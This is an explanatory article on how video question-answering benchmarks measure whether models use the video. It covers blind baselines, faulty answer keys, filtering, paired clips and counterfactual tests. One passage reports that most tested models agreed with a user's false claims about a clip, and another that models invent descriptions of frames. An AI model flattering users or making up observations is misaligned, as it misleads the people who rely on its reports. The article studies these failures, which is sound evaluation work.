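| Repeat the same prompt | Guesses that change between runs | Guesses that stay the same |
| Rotate the options | Preferences for a letter or position | Preferences for an option's content |
| Add unrelated models | One model's peculiar knowledge or preferences | Preferences that all the models share |
| Repeat the shuffling | The luck of a particular frame order | Errors in the ordered and blind runs |
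| Add new clips and questions | Uncertainty in the overall score | Wrong labels on existing items |

The fourth row matters for Temporal labels, which may be based on only two random orders. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) shuffled the frames in three ways, found standard deviations of up to 1.2 points in overall scores, and therefore treats differences below about 2.5 points as shuffling noise. The models in that study always gave their most likely answer, so repeating the same frame order would not have shown any of this variation.

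None of these procedures reliably exposes a stable, shared preference that happens to match the answer key. Asking the same question about two clips with different answers can expose it, as with the paired pictures in the earlier work on photographs. DementiaCare-Bench includes 38 training videos that show an incident twice, once with a common but unhelpful response from the caregiver and once with the recommended one. The same question, whether the response was appropriate, is asked about both clips, so a model that always gives the same answer can't be right about both.

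## Do the items a model misses without the video really need it?

Some do, but a model can also miss an item because the answer key is wrong, the question is unclear or the model failed to use a clue in the text. In Lee's tests on Video-MME, about half of the items missed without the video were also missed with it, so the results don't show whether those items need the video.

### What else is in the blind-wrong group?

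Besides items that need the video, the items a model misses without it can include at least five other kinds. The example about sound comes from Lim and colleagues, and the other examples come from Piercy and colleagues.

- The key is faulty. In an LVBench item about drummers, two options both read "Play synchronously most of the time", but only one of them counts as correct. A model that picks the other has given the right answer and gets no credit.
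- The question has no single clear answer. A QBench-Video item asks how clear the details of a crowd are. The options include both "Poor" and "Very poor", with no stated boundary between them.
- The answer is in the sound. One item asks what a speaker thinks of a film with the actor David Suchet. The speaker calls it "the perfect example", and the correct option is "Perfect", so a transcript is enough.
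- A wrong option is tempting. An EgoSchema item asks which two materials someone used to stir paint, and only one option names two. A careless reader might still choose "a thin wooden stick", because people often stir paint with one.
- The model lacks a fact. An LVBench item asks which floor Shibuya Sky, an observation deck in Tokyo, is on. Anyone who knows the building can answer without the clip.

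Gemini 3.6 Flash answered some of these items correctly without the video. They would have been in the blind-wrong group if a weaker model had been tested or if Gemini had guessed differently.

The audio test in Video-Oasis gives a rough idea of how much sound matters. On Video-MME, three models scored between 38% and 44% from the question and options alone, and between 64% and 65% with a transcript of the speech added. On RTV-Bench, the transcript added less than three points. The scores with and without the transcript don't cover exactly the same items, because Lim and colleagues left out clips without usable speech. Even so, many of the Video-MME items that models miss blind seem to need the soundtrack rather than the picture.

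A stronger model can also answer, without the video, many of the items that a weaker one misses. The blind scores from Zhang and colleagues imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered at least 24% of the items GPT-5-mini missed on Video-MME, and at least 37% of those it missed on Video-MMMU. Some of these answers will be lucky guesses.

### Rechecking the answers in LVBench

An outside company rechecked all 1,549 LVBench items for Piercy and colleagues. Each of the 34 annotators wrote an answer and noted which part of the video supported it before seeing the published key. They then chose an existing option if one matched.

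The annotators judged 19 items unanswerable. Of the other 1,530, they corrected the answer on 313 (20.5%), reworded the question on 137 and changed the wrong options on 356. These changes affected 466 items, many of which needed more than one.

Only some of the items in the 20.5% figure had a key that pointed to the wrong option. The annotators chose a different existing option on 94 items (6.1% of all items). On the other 219, they rewrote the text of the correct answer, which could mean anything from fixing a serious mistake to making the wording more precise.

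The table, which excludes the 19 unanswerable items, shows how the corrections affected two systems. Gaia is a proprietary agent that searches a video in several steps.

| System | Keys | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Visual gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Published | 84.12 | 40.65 | 43.47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Corrected | 84.90 | 41.76 | 43.14 |
| Gaia | Published | 82.22 | 38.43 | 43.79 |
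| Gaia | Corrected | 86.27 | 39.72 | 46.55 |

Gemini's visual gap hardly changed, and Gaia's grew by less than three points. Faulty keys therefore don't explain why these systems do so much better with the video. A wrong key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong with or without the video, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the effect.

The labels on individual items are less stable than the gap. Suppose a blind model's answers to the 94 items with a new correct option were spread evenly over the four options. About 24 items would change from blind-correct to blind-wrong, and another 24 or so would change the other way. Nearly 50 labels would change, but the blind score would not.

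Gemini's small improvement with the video is harder to explain. If 94 keys had been wrong, a model that watched carefully should have gained most of those items after the correction. Gaia gained a net 62 correct answers, but Gemini gained only 12. Gemini may have made the same mistakes as the original annotators, some of the corrections may be debatable, or Gemini may have learned the published answers during training. It isn't possible to tell from the totals which of these explanations apply.

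The new scores also apply corrected answer keys to the systems' existing responses, so they don't show how the systems would have answered the 137 reworded questions.

### Items that a model misses both ways

On Video-MME, the items that Lee's models got wrong without the video are the 31% they got right with it and the 32% they got wrong both ways. Only the first group is evidence that the video helped, and some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses.

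The second group is also why Lee's estimate that 70% of the items are "answerable regardless of visual input" is far too high. The models averaged 36.6% with a black screen, which, after the usual correction for guessing, suggests that they could work out only about 15% of the items from the text.

Among the items a model gets wrong without the video, the share it gets right with the video depends heavily on question type. The last column below is the first column of figures divided by the sum of the first two.

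| Question type | Right only with video (%) | Wrong both ways (%) | Share of blind-wrong items right with video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute perception | 47 | 21 | 69 |
| Object recognition | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Reading text on screen | 34 | 32 | 52 |
| Action recognition | 29 | 30 | 49 |
| Action reasoning | 22 | 36 | 38 |
| Temporal reasoning | 15 | 46 | 25 |

When the models missed a question about attributes, such as colours, without the video, they usually got it right with the video. On temporal reasoning, they still missed three-quarters of such questions. Those questions may well need the video, but these models couldn't use it to answer them, so their results are no direct evidence either way.

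The models had seven or eight billion parameters and saw at most 32 frames per video. A stronger system leaves fewer items unexplained. Scored against the published answer keys on LVBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash got 908 of the 1,530 answerable items wrong without the video and 243 wrong with it, so it answered at least 665 of the 908 (73%) correctly once it had the video.

Some items clearly need the video but are still too hard for a strong model. One LVBench item asks how many times two contestants circle together during a 14-second stretch. The answer key gives 13, and Gemini answered 18 both with and without the video. Piercy and colleagues doubt that any model could count the turns from one frame per second. A person would have to watch the video to answer, but comparing the two scores would not show this because Gemini was wrong both times.

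### Does the label belong to the item or the model?

If one model's results were a good guide to which items require the video, different models should mostly agree on which items they can answer only with the video.

At first sight, these items don't need the video. All three of Lee's models got the same 10.3% of Video-MME items right with the video and wrong without it, although each model alone did so on between 28% and 35% of the items. The overlap would have been about 3% if the models had succeeded on unrelated items, and 28% if they had agreed as much as their scores allow.

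Lee also compared the models' scores of +1, 0 or −1 on each item. The correlations between pairs of models were between 0.27 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All three models had the same score on 52.3% of the items. Most of these shared scores were 0, which two models can both get even if one answered the item correctly both times and the other got it wrong both times.

But luck could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the three models had identical abilities, so that they could all work out the same 15% of the items from the text and another 33% from the video, and that they guessed independently whenever they couldn't work out an answer. These shares match the models' average accuracy with and without the video. Even then, only about 14% of the items would be right only with the video for all three models, and the correlation between two models would be about 0.35.

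The observed figures are only somewhat lower, so the models may broadly agree about which items need the video. But models often make the same guesses. If these three did, identical abilities would have produced a correlation above 0.35, and the observed correlations would reflect more real disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different kind of agreement as evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 85% of the training questions that GPT-5-mini had missed without visual input. But a model that guessed at random would miss 75% of four-option questions and nearly all questions without options, and the dataset contains both kinds. If two in five of the missed questions had no options, it would also miss about 85% overall. The figure therefore can't show that the two models failed because both needed visual input.

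### Why do models score so low on filtered items?

Filtering also creates a problem when researchers test models on the remaining items. Lim and colleagues report that leading models do barely better than guessing on the 11,332 of 24,416 items that Video-Oasis kept.

That is accurate for some models. Chance is about 25.5%, GPT-4o scored 27.5%, and the open models scored between 26% and 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7%, well above chance.

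These low scores are partly a *selection effect*, a result of how the researchers chose the items. The frame-shuffling test shows how strong this effect can be. Eagle2.5 answered 52.2% of all the items correctly from shuffled frames, and it and two other models all got the same 8,280 items right. Removing those items would leave Eagle2.5 with 4,465 correct answers out of 16,136, or 27.7%, on the same test. The other two models would fall from 50.7% to 25.4% and from 52.4% to 28.0%.

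This calculation uses the models' existing answers, so the scores would have fallen to around 25–28% even if the removed items had been excellent tests of visual perception. The published scores on the remaining set are for frames in their normal order, so they don't have to fall by the same amount. But a model that answers an item correctly from shuffled frames will usually do so from ordered ones too.

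Models that took no part in the filtering can also lose points, because the same items tend to be easy for different models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was used in the text-based tests but not the shuffling test, scored 51.2% on the full collection and 29.2% on the remaining items, so it must have scored about 70% on the removed items. There is no way to tell how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score without its score on the full collection.

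#### Did the filter just select hard questions?

Lim and colleagues argue that the filter finds something other than difficulty. As evidence, they compared the items left after filtering with 6,609 questions that three strong models had all answered incorrectly. The two sets overlapped by 44.6%.

The overlap is larger than it seems because the sets differ so much in size. If the percentage is of the 11,332 remaining items, the overlap would have been only 58% even if every hard question had remained. On that reading, about 76% of the hard questions remained, compared with 46% of all questions, so which items remained evidently depended heavily on difficulty.

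Their other argument compares individual benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally scored higher on MVBench (71.2%) than on EgoSchema (62.4%), but the filter removed a smaller share of MVBench (66.0%) than of EgoSchema (75.8%). If the filter just removed easy questions, we would expect it to remove a larger share of MVBench.

This pair is an exception, however. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correlation between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's original accuracy and the share of items removed is about 0.88. This could be because shortcuts raise a model's score on a benchmark or because the filter removes more items from benchmarks that are easy for legitimate reasons, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

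#### Faulty items survive too

A filter that removes correctly answered items will tend to keep items with wrong answer keys, since three models are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer. Video-Oasis started with 1,345 LVBench items and kept 760. If 6.1% of the original keys marked the wrong option, as the recheck of LVBench suggests, about 83 of the 1,345 items had such a key. If the filter kept all of them, they would make up 11% of the remaining items.

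The true figure is probably lower, because Lim and colleagues also found faulty items. One check flagged 666 items on which five models all gave different answers. Another flagged 477 that Eagle2.5 could answer from any part of the video. Three people reviewed the flagged items and excluded 410 by majority vote. One excluded question asked where "the man with brown hair" was, although the video showed several.

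These checks would miss many wrong keys. If all five models choose the correct option but the key lists another, the first check misses the error because the models agree perfectly. The second check also misses it because Eagle2.5's answers never match the key.

### Is some of the difficulty real?

The best evidence that these items need the video comes from an experiment in which Lim and colleagues gave Eagle2.5 the part of the video that contained the answer. They used 2,945 items for which the correct time segments were known. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the 1,060 items that the filter had kept, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the 1,885 it had removed.

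The removed items had less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. With the correct segments, Eagle2.5 made about 24% fewer errors on the surviving items and 13% fewer on the removed ones. It evidently missed some of the surviving items because it hadn't found or properly sampled the relevant moment. Better frames can't help a model if the text already gives it the answer, or if the answer key is wrong and the model sees the video correctly.

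The improvement also varied by subject. Eagle2.5's score rose from 40.5% to 61.3% on questions about sequences and changes over time, but only from 22.9% to 27.5% on questions about spatial layout. Finding the right moment was therefore a smaller part of the problem on the spatial questions.

Even with the right segment, the model missed about half of the surviving items. Some may require abilities it lacks, and others may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Testing people on the same items would help separate these cases. If people did well with the video and poorly without it, the items would be sound but hard for the model. If people also did poorly with the video, the items would more likely be flawed.

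Human review also showed that the filter had removed items it should have kept. The filter removed 1,758 items solely because of the shuffling test, and reviewers restored 804 of them (46%) because they judged that the order of events mattered. One restored item asks what a basketball coach does after an interviewer's first question, and the answer is that he scratches his head. A model can choose that answer from a single frame of him doing it, without identifying when the question was asked.

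The restored items make up about 7% of the final set. This review didn't cover another 6,522 items that had failed both the shuffling test and at least one other test. Failing a second test is further evidence against them, but a person might still need the video to answer some of them.

### What happens if unsolved items are dropped?

DementiaCare-Bench does the opposite and drops the questions that its reference model, GPT-4o, can't reliably solve. This should remove many questions with wrong answer keys or no clear answer, because GPT-4o would rarely match a faulty key five times in a row.

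Sheikholeslami and colleagues acknowledge a disadvantage of the rule, which is that the benchmark contains no questions too hard for GPT-4o. A newer model that could follow a complicated sequence of events would have little chance to show it. The rule also favours models that resemble GPT-4o, including in their mistakes, since a question with a wrong answer key stays in the benchmark if GPT-4o reliably makes the same error.

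GPT-4o didn't reliably answer even the questions that passed. It had answered every "Temporal" question correctly in all five runs with ordered frames, but it scored only 61.8% on them in the final evaluation. The frames, prompt or model version may have differed between the two tests. Some questions may also have passed by luck, because the pipeline generated more temporal questions than it needed and kept those that passed.

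The five-attempt rule can also label a question Temporal by chance. Suppose GPT-4o has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, with or without the video. There is then about a 10% chance that it will answer incorrectly at least once in each of the three reduced conditions but never with ordered frames.

A test of another model suggests that some Temporal questions don't need the ordered video. Without frames, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 55.3% of the Temporal questions in a held-out part of the benchmark. Judging by the published scores, there were only about 40 of these questions, and some may have had just two options, so guessing could explain much of that result. The same model scored only 20.9% without frames on the questions labelled "Semantic", which supposedly need visual content but not its order.

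## If a model can answer without the video, does it ignore the video when it has it?

A model that can answer an item without the video doesn't necessarily ignore the video when it has it. A correct answer without the video shows that the text was enough for the model to find or guess the answer, but not whether the model uses the video when it has both.

Researchers sometimes draw the stronger conclusion anyway. Zhang and colleagues split each model's benchmark score into its blind accuracy and its visual gap. Blind accuracy is usually the larger part, so they conclude that most of the performance comes from "language priors rather than visual comprehension", where language priors are expectations learned from text. But the split only shows how much the model could have scored from the text alone, including lucky guesses.

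### When the text and the video agree

The text of the earlier item about a woman cracking eggs suggests that she whisks them. Suppose the video shows her doing so. A model that relies on the text and a model that relies on the video will both choose "whisks them in a bowl", so the right answer doesn't show which source a model used. To find out, we need to know what it would answer if the video showed something else. Sethuraman and colleagues point out that in ordinary videos the likely answer and the visible one are usually the same.

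Suppose two models take the same 100 items. The text suggests the right answer on 40 items and gives no clue on the other 60. Assume that both models decline to answer when they have no evidence, so neither gets items right by luck.

Model A answers from the video whenever it can recognise what happens, and otherwise from the text. Model B answers from the text whenever the text suggests an answer, and otherwise from the video. Both can recognise what happens in all of the first 40 clips and in 40 of the other 60. Now someone films new clips for the first 40 items, so that a different option is correct. In one of them, the woman cracks the eggs and then paints a fence. Both models can recognise what happens in the new clips.

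| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original items without video | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Original items with video | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| The 40 items with new clips | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

On the original items, the models give the same answers as each other, both with and without the video, so no analysis of those results could tell them apart. Model B also relies on the video for half of its 80 correct answers. A model can use the text for some items and the video for others.

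### Do models still get these items right with the video?

All three models in the Video-Oasis blind test answered the same 2,751 items correctly without the video. Lim and colleagues then tested three other systems on these items with the video. InternVL-3.5 got 77.0% right, LongViLA-R1 78.8% and VideoTool 74.0%.

Lim and colleagues see this as confirmation that their filter finds real shortcuts. We would expect this result if the three systems answered from the text, but also much the same result if they used the video and the items were easy to answer that way too.

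The remaining quarter, between about 580 and 720 items for each system, is also hard to interpret, because the systems that got these items wrong with the video aren't the ones that had answered them without it. The video may not have caused the errors. InternVL-3.5 may not have learned a fact that the other three models had, or it may not share a preference that happened to give them the right answer. To show that the video changed a system's answer, we need the same system's answer without the video.

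Lee's sorting of the Video-MME items compares each model's answers with and without the video. Its categories imply that, when given the real video, the models still got right about 82% of the questions they had answered correctly without it, and got about 18% wrong. A model that ignored the frames and always gave the same answer to the same question would have lost none. Some of the losses may just be one guess replacing another, but the frames did affect the output. For the 82% they kept, the models could have used the video or answered as they had without it.

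### An older version of the argument

Researchers who work on text debated this question first. They call a system that gets only part of each item a *partial-input baseline*, and a blind run is one example. After the hypothesis-only results of 2018, some dismissed high scores on the affected datasets as the result of superficial cues.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) objects by comparing the model to a student. A student who practises for a test with the relevant material removed has to learn tricks, but one who has all the material may learn to do the task properly, even though the tricks would also have worked.

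To test this, they took 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise she crosses the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same label as before and be wrong.

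RoBERTa, a language model trained on complete items, gave the new correct label on about 73% of the edited SNLI items, averaged over the six kinds of label change. It scored about 75% on another 300 edited items from a related task, so it was evidently using the premise. But when the label changed from neutral to "follows", RoBERTa got only 42% right, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The paper's claim that accuracy was "consistently" above 70% is therefore too strong.

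RoBERTa had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test items, so it probably still got some of the edited ones wrong because of cues in the hypotheses, unless the edited items were just harder. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". A high score from such a baseline is a reason to suspect that a model ignores the rest of the input, but doesn't prove it.

This shows that a model that could answer from part of the input doesn't necessarily ignore the rest, but it doesn't show that video models use the video. RoBERTa can process a premise as easily as a hypothesis, since both are short sentences. A video model may get far less usable information from its frames than from the question, which would make it more likely to rely on the text.

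#### A low blind score can mislead too

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made the opposite point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the label can always be worked out from the two words together but not from either one alone. A system given only one sentence can therefore do no better than chance using the code words, while a system given both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

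They found a milder form of this in the real data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised that to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. For example, given the noun "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because it had learned that people in sentences about cameras are usually smiling.

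Something similar could happen with video. Suppose a question asks what a child does next, and one frame shows a birthday cake. Even a model that can't follow the action could then make a good guess, "blows out the candles." It would need the video to make this guess, so the item could pass a blind test.

### Does the model combine the video with the question?

A model can use both inputs without relating them to each other. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, describe the simplest way of doing this, in which a model scores each possible answer by adding a number based on the text to a number based on the image:

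score(text, image) = text score + image score

Such a model has a definite limit. Suppose one clip shows a girl speeding up and another shows her slowing down, and we ask about each clip "Does she speed up?" and "Does she slow down?" Let s be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so that it answers "yes" when s is positive. If the model only adds, then:

s(speed-up question, speed-up clip) + s(slow-down question, slow-down clip) = s(speed-up question, slow-down clip) + s(slow-down question, speed-up clip)

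To get all four answers right, both terms on the left must be positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible. The model can get at most three right.

To find out whether a real model does more than add, Hessel and Lee run it on every text paired with every image, including the mismatched pairs. For each item, they then calculate a new score:

additive score = average for this text over all images + average for this image over all texts − average over all pairs

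If accuracy falls when these scores replace the original ones, the model had gained something from combining its inputs. For LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on Goyal and colleagues' balanced set of paired photographs, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on another balanced set, GQA. On seven other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, the replacement often made little or no difference, even for some complex models that had beaten simpler ones. The advantage of those complex models therefore usually did not come from relating the picture to the words.

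The method is hard to apply to current video benchmarks. With 500 items, it needs 250,000 runs. It also needs answers that mean the same thing in every item, such as "yes" and "no". If option B is "a red car" in one item and "in the kitchen" in another, averaging a clip's effect on B across questions is meaningless.

### One question, two clips

A simpler test is to ask the same question about two clips that have different answers. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) does this with 55,000 multiple-choice items about the physical world. Each clip is paired with a similar-looking clip that has the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Random guessing would score 25%, but a model that ignores the video and always answers a question the same way would score zero.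 The best open model tested scored 40.2%, and people scored 92.9%. Moezzi and colleagues note that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below chance on this test, which can happen when a model gives the same answer for both clips.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-by-two arrangement described above, with 600 sets of two short clips and two questions. Every question has two possible answers. The clips in a set show the same people and objects but differ in what happens, or in how fast, how forcefully or in what order it happens. GPT-5 got all four answers right in 46.3% of the sets, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.2% and people in 98.2%. For yes/no questions like the pair about the girl, a model that only added its inputs would never get all four right, so these models must be combining the question with the video at least some of the time.

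The published scores can also be used to calculate how often a model gave the same answer for both clips. The right answer always changes between the clips, so a model that repeats its answer gets exactly one of the two right. If a is the overall accuracy and b is the share of questions answered correctly for both clips, the share with repeated answers is 2(a − b). For GPT-5 that is 2 × (77.3 − 58.5) = 37.6%. The last two columns of the table use this formula and assume that the models always chose one of the two answers.

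| Model | Right for both clips (%) | Same answer for both (%) | Wrong for both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.2 | 32.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 58.5 | 37.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 18.1 | 79.4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 without video | 9.4 | 75.8 | 14.8 |

Without the video, GPT-5 received identical input for both clips, so when its answers differed, the cause must have been random variation. With the video, its answers differed much more often and were nearly always right when they did, so GPT-5 clearly doesn't ignore these videos. LLaVA-Video-7B gave the same answer for both clips about four-fifths of the time.

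#### Why would a model repeat its answer?

A model may repeat its answer because it relies on what the text suggests, or because it can't distinguish the clips. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation. They observe that models more often get both questions right for one clip than the same question right for both clips, and infer that textual patterns mislead the models more than visual errors do. But a model that wrongly detects the girl speeding up in both clips would produce the same pattern.

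Some repeated answers do seem to come from missing visual information. When Li and colleagues raised the sampling rate from one frame per second to five, the share of sets that Gemini 3 Pro got fully correct rose from 48.2% to 56.2%, but it fell to 49.7% at ten frames per second.

*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) provides more evidence that the visual input matters. It plays clips backwards or mirrors them, so that the correct answer changes from "left" to "right" or from "opens" to "closes", and uses only items where the new answer is already one of the options. On 1,350 reversed items, Qwen3-VL-4B was right about the original clip in 55.0% of cases but right about both versions in only 25.3%, so it followed the change on fewer than half of the items it first got right. It gave the same answer to both versions on 46.1% of the items.

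Two small models in the same study appear to differ only in their vision encoder. The one with SigLIP, an encoder trained on still images, repeated its answer on 49.4% of the reversed items and 62.8% of the mirrored ones. The one with V-JEPA, an encoder trained on video, did so on 40.1% and 48.1%. This suggests that a preference for the text is not the whole explanation, because changing the encoder should then have made little difference.

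Sethuraman and colleagues looked for the missing information inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training simple classifiers on its internal features. Information about camera movement was barely present even at the vision encoder, where a classifier got 39.3% right, with chance at 25%. Classifiers could detect temporal cues at the encoder, but their accuracy fell to chance by the last layers of the language model. The language model therefore hardly received the information about camera movement, while it did receive the temporal cues but didn't keep them in a form the classifiers could detect.

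### Clips that contradict the likely answer

TimeBlind's questions don't favour either answer, as GPT-5's text-only accuracy of 47.3% suggests. They test whether a model can use the video, but not whether it would still do so when the text strongly suggests a different answer. Testing that requires a clip that contradicts what the text suggests, as in the invented example.

Sethuraman and colleagues created such conflicts for their questions about the order of cooking steps by rearranging the videos so that, for example, food was served before it was cooked. People scored 94.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%, GPT-5-nano 24.5% and four open models between 14% and 20%. Gemini usually answered according to the video rather than the usual order of a recipe.

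When models made errors, they chose the answer that fits the usual recipe between 56% and 70% of the time, compared with 2.6% for people. These figures include the tests with blank and unrelated clips, so they don't show how often models followed the recipe when the video contradicted it. They also leave out correct answers, so a high share doesn't mean a model made many errors. Gemini has one of the highest shares, at 68.1%, but made far fewer errors on the rearranged clips than the other models.

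The text can also contradict the video. In another test, the user claims to be a video expert, makes a false statement about the clip and asks whether it is true. People rejected 89.6% of these statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, less than the 50% expected from random answers. These models tended to agree with the user, but that doesn't show that they would also prefer a likely answer option when nobody had vouched for it.

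A conflict test needs clips that the model can follow. Moezzi and colleagues showed five models 50 simulated collisions that obeyed the laws of physics and 50 that broke them, and asked whether an object changed direction. A model that relied on its expectations should do well on the first set and badly on the second. The models scored 57–60% on the first set and 46–63% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. The largest drop, GPT-4o's fall from 59% to 47%, is within the range of chance for so few clips. Most likely the models could hardly see the motion, so we can learn little from the test about how they would answer if they could see it.

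The conflict test shows which source a model follows when the text and video disagree, but even a clear result doesn't necessarily show which source it used to answer the original item. A model might rely on the text as long as the video looks roughly as expected, and use the video only when something is obviously out of place. That model would pass the conflict test even though it had answered the original item from the text.

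The closest equivalent of Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment would pair the items that a particular model had answered correctly without the video with new clips that make another option correct. *V-JEPA-LM* comes close to this, but it chooses items by their wording, regardless of whether a model could answer them without the video.

### Changing the question instead of the video

Researchers can also keep the video and change the text. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) uses five-option questions about the order in which a named character changes outfits during a television episode. The models get 16 frames from the whole episode.

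By the usual comparison, InternVL2-8B needs the video. On 129 questions about *The Big Bang Theory*, it scored 38.0% with the video and 18.6% with black frames. Adding the video corrected 31 wrong answers and made 6 right answers wrong, an imbalance that chance can't plausibly explain.

The researchers then replaced the character's name with that of another main character, leaving the video and the options unchanged. InternVL2-8B changed its answer on only 26.6% of the questions. Across three open models and three shows, the figure ranged from 4.0% to 30.6%. Models changed their answer more often when the new character was of a different gender. InternVL2-8B did so for 40.0% of these swaps, compared with 11.9% of swaps within a gender.

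Here the model used the video but didn't properly combine it with the question. It may have picked an option whose outfits it recognised in the frames, with little regard for who wore them. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received 32 frames instead of 16, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 46.0%, but it responded to name changes about as rarely as before. A model can therefore have a large visual gap and still fail to answer the question that was asked.

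The 4–31% range is hard to judge because nobody knows what the right figure would be. After a swap, the new character's outfits may not appear in any of the options. The option "I don't know" would often have been the best answer, but the models seldom chose it. They also strongly preferred certain letters, and InternVL2-8B chose E 42% of the time, which would make its answers less sensitive to any change in the text or the video.

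*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* combines the two approaches. It starts with clips that show the scene but not the answer, then changes either the question or the video for the same item to compare how much a model's response depends on each.

### Clips that have nothing to do with the question

A model that uses the video should decline to answer when the clip is unrelated to the question. Sethuraman and colleagues tested this by pairing cooking questions with unrelated footage. People responded correctly 96.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4%, but the open models did so only 17–23% of the time.

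Gemini's result is good evidence that it checks the video against the question. The low scores are more ambiguous. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) describes a "forced-choice bias", a tendency to pick an option even when none is right. A model with this bias might recognize that the clip shows a garage and still choose a cooking step, because it has learned to treat every question as answerable.

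Al-Ratrout and colleagues found that models also rarely decline to answer when the clip matches the question. They added the option "I cannot determine this from the video" to all 129 questions. InternVL2-8B chose it 3.1% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 11.6% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B never, although all three got most of the questions wrong. If a model almost never declines, its rate of declining can't show whether it detects a mismatched clip.

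The options can also make a model look better than it is. If one option describes a ball floating upwards, the model only has to check for that, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. *FADE* (2026) tests for this by presenting the same impossible event with a question and options, with the question alone, and with a plain request to describe the clip. A model that succeeds only with the options can confirm a suggested event but may not be able to find it on its own.

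### Can the model's written reasoning settle it?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain evidence about whether they used the video. If it mentions a chip in the bowl's rim that is visible in the clip but not hinted at in the text, that detail must have come from the frames. The model may still have chosen "whisks them in a bowl" from the text and then described the frames, so the detail doesn't show that the answer depended on the video.

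Less specific descriptions are weaker evidence because they can read like eyewitness accounts even when the model has made up the video, as with the grooming cat, or misdescribed a real one, as with the Newton's cradle.

Written reasoning is more informative when researchers change the input and see whether the reasoning changes too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with photographs. In one example, the question is "What is the woman pushing?", and the edited picture no longer contains the stroller. If a model's explanation still describes a stroller, that description can't have come from the edited picture. For video, researchers could compare what a model writes when the woman whisks the eggs with what it writes when she paints the fence.

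## Can the gap between scores with and without video rank models?

The gap between scores with and without video does not rank models reliably. It can shrink when a model gets better at answering from the text, even if its vision is as good as before, and a fault in either run can change it by 15 points or more. Many of the published differences between models are also too small to distinguish from chance.

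### Twenty models on the same 600 items

Lee ran twenty models, most with 2 to 78 billion parameters, on 600 Video-MME items, once with the real video and once with a black screen. The gap between the two scores ranged from −4.8 to 32.6 points. The table shows nine of the models. The last column isn't in Lee's paper. That column and the "4-bit" label are explained below.

| Model | With video (%) | Black screen (%) | Visual gap (points) | Normalised gap (%) |
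|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (4-bit) | 70.3 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.2 | 23.7 | 31.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.0 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 44.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 58.3 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (4-bit) | 66.7 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.4 | 40.7 | 10.7 | 18.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 44.0 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (4-bit) | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
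| InternVL2-76B (4-bit) | 30.8 | 35.7 | −4.8 | −7.5 |

Sighted accuracy and the gap are strongly correlated in the published scores, although Lee describes them as "weakly correlated" and argues that accuracy and dependence on the video are separate properties. The correlation is about 0.90 across all twenty models, and still about 0.85 without the two large InternVL models at the bottom of the table. Some correlation is inevitable because the gap is calculated from the sighted score. It is this strong because the sighted scores vary about twice as much as the blind ones, so ranking these models by gap gives roughly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

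As evidence that the gap is only weakly linked to accuracy, Lee points out that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 12 times the gap of Nemotron Nano but only 1.4 times its accuracy. These ratios are misleading because Nemotron's gap is close to zero. In percentage points, the models differ by 19 in accuracy and 27 in gap.

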